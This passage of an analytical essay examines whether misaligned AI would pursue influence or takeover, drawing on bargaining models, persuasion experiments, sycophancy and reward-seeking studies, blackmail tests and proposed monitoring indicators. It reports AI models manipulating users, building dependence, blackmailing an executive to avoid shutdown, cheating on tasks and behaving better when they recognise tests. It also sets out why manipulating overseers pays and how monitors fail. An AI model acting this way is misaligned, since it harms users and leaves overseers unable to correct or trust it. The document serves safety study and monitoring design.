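Another way to avoid conflict is to give AI systems something to lose. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein argued in 2026 that rights to make contracts and own property would let AI systems and people trade repeatedly, to their mutual benefit. Their argument does not cover the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni, 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*).

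Mohseni objects to relying on legal rights because they support trade only while an AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules. Suppose an AI gains 5 a year from trade with people and values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. It would lose about 50 by ending the trade. If it learned to make most of what it had been buying and its gain fell to 0.5 a year, it would lose only about 5. Rights could still be useful while AI systems were powerful but needed people.

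### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

Even a successful bargain might be bad for people. Mohseni compares the outcome with the world before AI, whereas most earlier work compared peace with war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If people had 100 before AI and a conflict would leave them with 60, they would accept an offer of 70. Both sides would prefer this settlement to a conflict, but people would be 30 worse off than if the AI had never existed. An AI that could outbid people for land and energy would also reduce what they would have if the talks failed, even without a war.

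In Mohseni's model, people need some share x of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in their hands, they need only a tenth as much. An AI that does not care about people will leave them that share only if

D + K > x,

where D is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, and K is the cost people can impose on it, as a fraction of its potential output. Together they measure people's leverage. If x is 0.1 and the AI needs people for 30 percent of its output, a deal that leaves them better off is possible. If it needs them for only 5 percent, they must also be able to destroy or withhold more than another 5 percent. Even with enough leverage, people may not get such a deal, because an AI with strong bargaining power will offer just enough to keep them working.

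Once people have lost their leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. If the AI always wants more resources and keeps getting better at using them, it gives up more and more of its own goal by leaving resources to people. It will then leave them enough only if it cares about them almost to the exclusion of that goal. If it wants only a limited amount, moderate concern for people may be enough.

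People may also try to stop AI development while they still have leverage. Mohseni shows that a rule to halt any highly capable AI could backfire, because it gives every capable system, even an aligned one, a reason to seem less capable than it is.

Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less and that the losses people can impose on it will shrink relative to its output. Neither assumption is a result of the model, and AI may continue to need people if new kinds of human work keep appearing. The model is most useful as a warning that, even in peace, an AI could get nearly everything it wanted through offers that people had good reason to accept, without overriding anyone's formal authority.

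### Influence that grows with use

The three-option example treats influence as something an AI can simply buy. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how it grows when an AI can do nothing except give advice. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done without it. Reliance then changes to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

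where η is how strongly the AI's message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman's illustration is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone.

The adviser in this model seeks approval and has no desire for power. A plain, helpful answer wins the most immediate approval. A message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so it earns less at first, but people who rely on the adviser rate its later answers more highly. In the paper's example, the first such message lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises reliance from zero to 1 percent, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, these gains total about 0.097 over fourteen later rounds and about 0.102 over fifteen. The best policy is therefore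 to start building dependence in a sixteen-round session but never to do so in a fifteen-round one.

If the sessions never end and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser keeps building dependence until the person follows its advice about 47 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it continues to about 90 percent. The same system could therefore pass every test in short conversations and still build dependence in long ones. Checking messages one at a time would not help, because the danger comes from the growth of reliance over many messages, and a single message can shift the person's behaviour only as far as their present reliance allows.

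A firm limit on how much people rely on the AI would protect their ability to pursue their own plans. Clearing the AI's memory before it benefits from people's dependence would remove its reason to build that dependence. Neither measure would undo what people had already done on the AI's advice.

People in this model either obey the advice or ignore it. Oberman leaves out people who learn from the advice and make a better plan, so the model may exaggerate how much control people lose. It also leaves out changes in what people want, which could make the loss greater. The model explains how an AI could gain a great deal of influence without wanting it, as the port's merchants did. It doesn't explain why an AI would prefer influence to force, because the adviser cannot attempt a takeover.

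### The cost of being overruled

People may overrule an AI as well as shut it down. *The Veto Variable* compares what the AI could do about this. It could comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers, remove them, or move to computers that people do not control. In slightly simplified notation, each alternative to compliance is worth

qG − c − hL

more than compliance. Here q is the chance that it works, G is the gain if it does, and c is the cost of trying. People may catch the AI and intervene when they otherwise would not have, which happens with probability h and costs it an extra L.

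An AI that removed humanity altogether would end its losses from human intervention but also lose everything people supply. In Saklakov's example, the AI loses about 50 of a possible 100 to the risk of shutdown. If people's work accounted for 60 of that 100, the AI would be worse off removing them, even if doing so took no resources and was certain to succeed.

Overseers have less protection than humanity as a whole, because an AI would lose very little labour by locking a few thousand operators and regulators out of their systems. The same is true if the AI's goal is human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat that goal, but manipulating its overseers would reduce total welfare only slightly. With perhaps 20,000 overseers in a world of 8.1 billion people, even losing all their welfare would reduce the total by only about 2.5 parts in a million. Manipulation would matter much more if the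 goal included everyone's interest in having overseers who can still say no.

An AI can also reduce the risk of being overruled by earning people's trust. If it did this in the three-option example and gave up the same 5 percent, honest conduct would be worth 79.3, the same as manipulation. *The Veto Variable* distinguishes the two by what the overseers know. Overseers who trust the AI still have accurate information and a working veto that they choose not to use, whereas manipulation removes the information or options that would have led them to use it. The record of interventions could look the same in both cases.

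The paper supports its argument with the behaviour of employees, companies and government contractors, who often lobby the people they answer to, withhold information from them and make themselves hard to replace, but almost never overthrow them. This is reasonable evidence that influence is common where removing those in charge is too difficult, although employees also have moral inhibitions that an AI might lack. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because it would do better to keep them well informed.

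### How far the comparison with empires holds

Governance costs often kept empires from annexing territory, but they might matter little to an AI that could use copies of itself as administrators or that only wanted to prevent a shutdown. This favours seizure, as it would in Lake's theory, but copies would also make influence easier, which reduces the advantage. An AI might already be the adviser that every official uses, whereas Britain could not place a trusted adviser with every official in Buenos Aires.

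British influence in Bengal and Egypt depended on local rulers, and it collapsed when foreign demands ruined them. An AI that wanted only trust and continued operation might take nothing its intermediaries would notice, and might even make them rich. It could also work through thousands of people at once, so losing one of them would matter less than losing a khedive. Influence would then last longer, which makes it more attractive than seizure. But an AI that wanted ever more might drain its intermediaries, as the East India Company did. In Mohseni's model, people who compete to supply the same thing to an AI also bid away their gains, much as each new nawab had to promise the Company more.

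Rivals kept one another from taking over China, and rival AI systems might restrain one another in the same way. Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent system would probably share the world with many slightly weaker ones, some of them monitoring it. That would make a takeover riskier and give the system more reason to prefer influence. But if the weaker systems also stopped working for people, or joined the stronger one, people would be in serious trouble. This danger is greater with AI than it was with empires, because a system and its monitors may be copies or closely related.

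Mohseni shows how such monitoring could fail. Suppose aligned systems leave 10 percent of their resources to people, while misaligned systems keep everything and so can grow faster. Monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30 percent of their resources, for an average penalty of 15 percent, which is enough to make misalignment a disadvantage. But if the monitors come from the same population, the penalty falls as misaligned systems spread among them. Once more than a third of all systems are misaligned, the average penalty is below 10 percent and misaligned systems grow faster than aligned ones. An agent therefore has more reason to prefer influence when its rivals are independent, because rivals that are likely to share its faults make seizure easier.

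Empires depended on local labour both before and after annexation. AI systems now depend on people to build their chips and run their power stations. Suppose that, in the three-option example, an AI that takes over loses the part of its reward that comes from human work. If that part is more than about a fifth, influence is better than a takeover that is certain to succeed and involves no other loss. If it is more than about half, compliance is also better than such a takeover. This dependence strongly favours influence for now, but it would protect people less if an AI could seize control and keep them working, as Germany did in occupied France. It could also end, unlike empires' dependence on taxpayers.

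The risk of detection mostly favours influence over takeover. Europeans took over Egypt's finances in public, but an AI could spread its influence across millions of private conversations. A takeover attempt would be harder to hide, and developers can look for one in ways that no weaker state could use against an empire. They can read a system's records or stage a false opportunity to seize control and see whether the system takes it. An AI that cannot tell a real opportunity from a test is less likely to succeed in a takeover. Records could also reveal influence, but only if someone compared many conversations over a long period.

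The possibility of retraining is the strongest reason to expect an AI to seize control where an empire would not. Argentina could default on its loans but could not change what its British creditors wanted, whereas developers can change an AI's goals. They also regularly replace their models with newer ones, however much people like the old ones. This puts the AI in the position of the declining side in Fearon's model. Suppose retraining and replacement together create a 5 percent risk per step that influence cannot reduce. Compliance is then worth about 17 and influence about 16, so building influence is no longer worthwhile. A free takeover attempt becomes attractive at a 17 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent before.

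An AI that cares only about its present task loses nothing when its developers replace it. If an AI has longer-term goals that its successor will not share, replacing it every few weeks gives it little time to make people dependent on it, but also leaves it little to lose by attempting a takeover. Short deployments are therefore a safer defence against influence while a takeover attempt would almost certainly fail.

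## What experiments and usage records show about AI influence

Models of an AI's choice between influence and takeover assume that the AI could influence people if it tried, and that it might have a reason to try. Researchers have tested the first assumption on tens of thousands of people, but the second mostly in invented situations. The two assumptions are separate because a system can be persuasive without pursuing any goal. How much people already rely on AI is a third question, since they can come to depend on a system that did nothing to encourage it.

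### Changing people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of AI persuasion, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people nearly 12 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI.

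Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the listener's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. People who could never afford to train a leading model can therefore still build persuasive AI.

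Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average. A prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 percent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These results compare AI persuasion with no persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who argue competitively or professionally, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion on UK policy issues, relative to a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

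| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with the different groups of human persuaders.

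The AI normally answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and participants who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

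These results are relevant to Kastner's scenario, in which an AI keeps a chief executive in control of a president through subtle political manipulation. A system that wins by producing more claims per minute has an advantage in a text conversation with a stranger, but it may not know which of a president's advisers to flatter. The experiments don't show whether AI can judge that, because nobody in them had an office, an ally or a rival to manage.

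### How long the effect lasts, and whether people act on it

The effect of a single conversation with AI mostly fades within months, whereas British bankers' influence over Argentina lasted for decades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated the same statements. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

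About a seventh of the effect remained after ten months, far more than the ten-thousandth or so that would have remained if opinions had kept slipping back at the first month's rate. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts after the rest has gone. An assistant that people consult every day might also renew its effect each time. None of these experiments followed people who discussed the same issue with the same AI for months, so they can't show whether the effects would add up.

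Changing people's opinions is also of little use to anyone who needs them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Talking with AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

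Across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, how much the conversations changed people's opinions had almost no correlation with how much they increased petition signing. Presenting facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions. It increased signing by 16 points, the least of eight strategies, while a prompt that let the model mix every strategy increased it by nearly 24. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but the increase in signing came mostly from existing supporters.

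An AI seeking political influence might therefore find it easier to identify people who already agree with its aims and get them to act than to change people's minds. This would be harder to recognise as manipulation, because each person would be acting on a view they already held.

The results for donations were similar. The 2026 comparison with human experts included 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later.

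All of these people were in paid studies, which gave them a reason to keep reading, whereas most people outside a study can close the window. The actions also took little effort, and signing a petition is a much smaller step than handing over a password or changing a vote. Because the choice of strategy made so little difference to whether people signed, Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle for a would-be persuader is getting people to engage at all. People already engage with a popular assistant, so it doesn't face that obstacle.

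Developers have begun to test whether a model could run a whole influence campaign by itself. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and no longer separates strong models from one another.

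### Influence in the service of approval

In all these experiments, a person told the AI to persuade. The first evidence that a system might try to influence people without being told to came from work on flattery. Training a chatbot on its users' ratings rewards whatever earns a good rating, and manipulating the user can earn one.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate users. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model now long out of date, on ratings from users played by other language models. In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed, but the user could not see the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip.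 In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that such things were fine.

The most troubling result came when only 2 percent of the users were gullible. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their worst ideas, while giving nearly everyone else proper advice. A developer who sampled a few dozen conversations would probably have missed the manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and offensive language than they had before training. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the manipulation sometimes became subtler instead of disappearing.

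The users were simulated, and the researchers had set some of them up to reward bad advice. A milder case soon occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it praised everything they said. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

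A model might also learn to please whatever scores it, which during much of training is an automated grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that shares their aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

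The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The copy from early in the run broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the copy from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. On average, the gap also grew during the run in fourteen sets of coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied.

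The researchers used training to give the models these beliefs because models tend to recognize when a prompt describes an artificial scenario. When told of a conflict between the grader and the user, some models reasoned that it must be a test and chose the user because they thought a tester would want that.

The figures describe unfinished models that OpenAI never released in that form. Pleasing a grader also differs from seeking influence. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek approval as its final aim or as a way to protect some other aim, for example by keeping developers from modifying it. Their method can't distinguish between these motives. Christiano's second scenario depends on the difference, because its systems behave well to gain more responsibility. A model that wanted only a high score would have no use for responsibility in itself, though it might have a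 reason to influence whoever gives the score.

### Leverage when a model faces replacement

The best-known test of whether AI will use leverage over people is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave each of 16 models from several companies an email account at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. When the firm's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Instructions not to do such things made the threats less common but did not stop them.

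This is a crude form of informal influence, because the executive would have kept the job and the authority to run the firm but used that authority as the model wished. In a second, more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Many models cancelled it, which is closer to overt takeover. But no scenario let a model choose between the two options with different risks, so the study can't show which a model would prefer.

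The setting was also highly artificial. The researchers put the secret and the plan to replace the model side by side in a handful of emails, and left the model few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail. Many models chose blackmail even when the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal. An agent that cared only about the goal would have lost nothing by being replaced, so these models were not making the calculation that Carlsmith and Saklakov describe. They may have been protecting themselves, or they may have been continuing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

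Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs might explain part of the gap.

### What developers report about current models

System cards, in which developers describe their own safety tests of new models, have been mostly reassuring about alignment. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well in alignment tests as Claude Opus 4.8. In July, it rated the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 "very low". In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse in its automated audit than an earlier Opus model. After Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk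 of misalignment remained "low" but disputed other parts of the assessment.

These ratings combine many kinds of misbehaviour, so a model could do well overall and still tend to make people depend on it. The developer also produced the ratings itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report's listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

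An automated audit puts a model through many invented situations and looks for bad behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and judged that recognising a test had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for hardly estimating how this affects the results. If the model behaves better whenever it notices a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

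A small experiment suggests that this can happen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7 percent. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. This is only an early indication, because the work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single environment. The experiment also concerned cheating at tasks, not influence over people.

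Staged opportunities to seize control are a weaker deterrent if a system can recognise most tests, because it can decline every fake opportunity and still wait for a real one. Its clean record would then be little evidence of its intentions. The same applies to tests for influence.

### How much people already rely on AI

In December 2025, Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined a week of ordinary conversations with Claude, about 1.5 million in all, using software that kept them from reading individual chats. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they looked for conversations that could lead a user to hold false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for such harm rather than the harm itself. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each conversation that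 passed a first filter.

Only about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, typically because Claude confirmed something it should have questioned. For example, Claude agreed with some users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. Severe cases in which people handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions were less common, but each kind still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

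The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent in software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use.

Some transcripts also contained signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or roughly 700 of the 1.5 million, users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, with some saying "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a minimum, because people who regret taking advice seldom return to report it.

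In most of these cases, users took the initiative by asking Claude whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner loved them, or what to write next, and they seldom pushed back on the answer. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

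The ratings link these records to the experiments on approval and to Oberman's model, in which an adviser builds dependence to win approval. Claude's users do approve of at least some exchanges in which they give up their own judgement, so a company that trained on such ratings without correcting for this would reward such exchanges. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

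Far more people ask AI for ordinary advice. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and classified about 29 percent as practical guidance, which includes tutoring, health questions and how-to advice. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users late that year, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in the UK about the week before the July 2024 general election and found that as many as 13 percent of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. In their experiments, people who consulted AI learned about as much as people who searched the web.

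Most reliance on AI is useful, and most of it gives the AI no more control than a reference book has. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. A driver who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation works better has lost a skill but can still decide where to go. Reliance gives someone leverage only if stopping would be difficult and somebody can exploit that difficulty.

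Protests from users can make a developer delay retiring a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they thought of the old model as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though that probably meant hundreds of thousands of people.

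The attachment of a small minority thus delayed GPT-4o's replacement by about six months but did not prevent it. If the delay had mattered to GPT-4o, its popularity would have been useful to it, much as the good opinion of Cairo's bondholders was useful to a khedive. But there is no sign that the model tried to win this protection. OpenAI had trained it to be agreeable, and people became fond of it.

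### Popularity and pursuit

We can't tell from the figures on reliance, just as we can't from those on Argentina's trade with Britain, whether the stronger side ever used its position. An AI that had deliberately cultivated its users to avoid being replaced would have left much the same record as GPT-4o did. Its advice might not reveal the strategy either, because, as Oberman notes, a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to do anyway.

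A deployed system that sought influence for its own ends would steer many users, over weeks or months, in a direction that neither they nor its developer had chosen. The clearest sign would be that it continued even when doing so lowered its ratings, because flattery learned from ratings should stop once it no longer improves them. No published study has documented a deployed system behaving this way.

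That absence is only modestly reassuring, because few studies could have found such a thing. In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the AI its aim. The blackmail tests lasted only a few emails, and a model may have recognised them as tests. The study of Claude conversations covered a great many users but analysed each conversation separately, so it could not show whether a person grew more dependent over time. It also did not test whether the advice given to thousands of people leaned in the same direction.

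Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure tendencies other than a wish to please graders, and it might be adapted to study whether a model encourages users to depend on it. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that developers keep the systems their users can't do without, and another on documents saying that users' attachment makes no difference. If only the first copy began to discourage people from asking their friends or checking its answers, it would be encouraging dependence so that developers would keep it. If both copies did so equally, habit or a desire for approval would be the likelier explanation. The conversations would need to be long enough for people to come to rely on the model, and the participants could not know what the researchers were looking for.

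## Which warning signs monitoring should target

An auditor could adapt Thompson's three measures of British influence in Argentina to an AI system by asking whose preference prevails when the system's interests conflict with people's, who gains from its advice, and which people or firms depend on it for their position. The research on AI suggests also checking how hard the system is to replace, whether its copies share the same biases, and what assets or passwords it controls.

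All six signs can have innocent causes.

| Sign | What to measure | Who could measure it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's preference prevails | How often people who meant to replace or restrict the AI change their minds after consulting it | Outside auditors, with customers' help | The AI's advice was right |
| The AI gains from its own advice | Computing power, permissions and money it receives afterwards | Customers' finance and IT departments | Useful tools get bigger budgets |
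| People's positions depend on the AI | Share of a firm's revenue or an official's work that relies on one model | Procurement offices and regulators | Any successful product creates specialists |
| The AI is hard to replace | Days and money needed to switch to another model | Customers, and regulators of essential services | Custom software and staff habits |
| Many copies lean the same way | The overall tilt of thousands of answers to one question | The developer, or auditors with test accounts | Copies share the same training |
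| The AI controls assets or credentials | Accounts, passwords and payment rights it holds, and how fast a person could revoke them | Security teams, cloud providers and banks | It needs them for its work |

### How to take the measurements

Nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want, so it is hard to tell whether it has gotten what it wanted. But staying in use, gaining wider access and avoiding correction would help it with most goals, so auditors can focus on its advice about these.

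For example, an auditor could ask the model whether a company should keep its present AI system, always giving the same evidence about costs and errors. In half of the trials, the present system is the model itself, and in the other half it is a competitor's. If the model recommends keeping itself 80 percent of the time and keeping the competitor's system 50 percent of the time, it favours itself by 30 percentage points. The developer might have caused this gap by training the model to praise the developer's products. To help check this, the auditor could run a third set of trials about an unrelated product from the same developer, which a model that had only learned to promote the developer should also favour.

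Biased advice gives the AI influence only if people follow it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes, "including over the resistance of others". They are mainly concerned with people who use AI to gain power, but the definition also applies to an AI. An auditor would need to record what customers intended to do before they consulted the model, then count how many followed its advice instead.

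Thompson's question about gains needs more care, because an AI's users could profit and still be under its influence. Monitors can learn more from what the AI itself receives, particularly if the AI could later use it for something else. For example, extra computing power for a busy month is less worrying than a permanent right to rent servers.

To track AI's gains across a whole economy, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. It also suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. In politics, it proposes measuring the complexity of legislation, because legislators who can't understand a law without AI have to rely on its interpretation. These measures could reveal a loss of human influence even if no AI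 system had sought it.

Monitoring should check above all whether people who depend on an AI also decide its future. It is not unusual for a consultant to earn a living by configuring one model, but if that consultant also sits on the committee that chooses next year's model, the AI has a supporter with a personal stake in keeping it. Public bodies could require such people to declare this interest, as many already do for shareholdings.

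Customers could measure dependence with a drill. An insurer might move its claims department to another supplier's model for a week each year and record the delays and mistakes. If the switch took two days the first year and twelve the next, the insurer would find it harder to refuse its supplier. Banks in the European Union already have to plan how they would leave the technology suppliers that their critical work relies on. A second drill could remove AI entirely. A department that copes with a rival model but not without AI has lost some of its own ability, although no single system has much leverage over it.

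A slight lean in an AI's advice is impossible to detect in one conversation and hard to detect even in a thousand. Suppose town councils ask an assistant to choose between two equally good software suppliers, and it picks one of them 52 percent of the time. In 1,000 conversations, chance alone typically moves the figure by about 1.6 points, so a 2-point lean would not stand out. The typical variation falls to 0.5 points in 10,000 conversations, and the lean would then be very hard to dismiss as chance.

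Only the developer can see 10,000 real conversations of this kind. Even with that data, a preference for one supplier proves little by itself, because copies of one model will share any quirk that training gave them. The preference becomes suspicious if the assistant keeps favouring whichever supplier's software would give it more access.

Assets and credentials are the easiest of the six to count. The most revealing are those the AI acquired without approval, those it holds but has no use for in its work, and those nobody could revoke within an hour. Passwords that an employee shared to save time may look suspicious in this tally, but a security team can ask the employee about them.

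### Most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 percent of deployed AI systems seek influence for their own ends, and that a warning sign appears in 90 percent of those systems and 30 percent of harmless ones. Among 10,000 systems, 90 of the 100 influence-seeking ones would show the sign, but so would 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A system that shows the sign would therefore have about a 3 percent chance (90 in 3,060) of being an influence-seeking one.

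It is easier to combine several signs using odds. The sign is three times as common in bad systems as in harmless ones, so each independent sign multiplies the odds by three. Three signs give

(1/99) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/99,

which is a probability of 27/126, or about 21 percent. The 1 percent starting point is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 10 percent of systems were bad, one sign would raise the probability to 25 percent and three would raise it to 75 percent.

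The signs may also be far from independent. A popular model is hard to replace, supports many people's livelihoods, and gets a growing budget, all because it is good. In the extreme case, any system with one of these signs has all three. An auditor who had found the first would then learn nothing from finding the other two, and the probability would still be 3 percent.

Schemes that count warning signs can count one incident several times. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0 to 5, and level 4 includes cases where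 three or more indicators converge. But a single lie to an operator could count as scheming, deception and self-preservation at once. Three indicators from separate incidents would be much stronger evidence.

How certain an operator needs to be depends on the response it is considering. Suppose that leaving a bad system in place does 20 times as much harm as withdrawing a harmless one. Withdrawal is then worthwhile once the probability that the system is bad exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. One sign would not justify withdrawal, but two independent signs would, because they raise the probability to about 8 percent. A less drastic response, such as reading more of the system's records, could be worthwhile after one sign.

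The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the same example, a system without the sign has only about a 1 in 700 chance of being bad, assuming bad systems can't hide it.

### Signs that appear only in a conflict

Useful models become popular and hard to replace, so these signs are common in harmless systems. But being useful doesn't explain why a model would hide a rival's better test results from a customer who is thinking of switching. Suppose this kind of concealment appears in only half of bad systems and 1 percent of harmless ones. One clear instance would then raise the probability that a system is bad from 1 percent to about 34 percent, more than the three weaker signs would together.

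Britain's dealings with Russia and the Ottoman Empire over free trade were revealing for the same reason. When two parties want the same thing, the record looks the same whether one controls the other or they merely agree.

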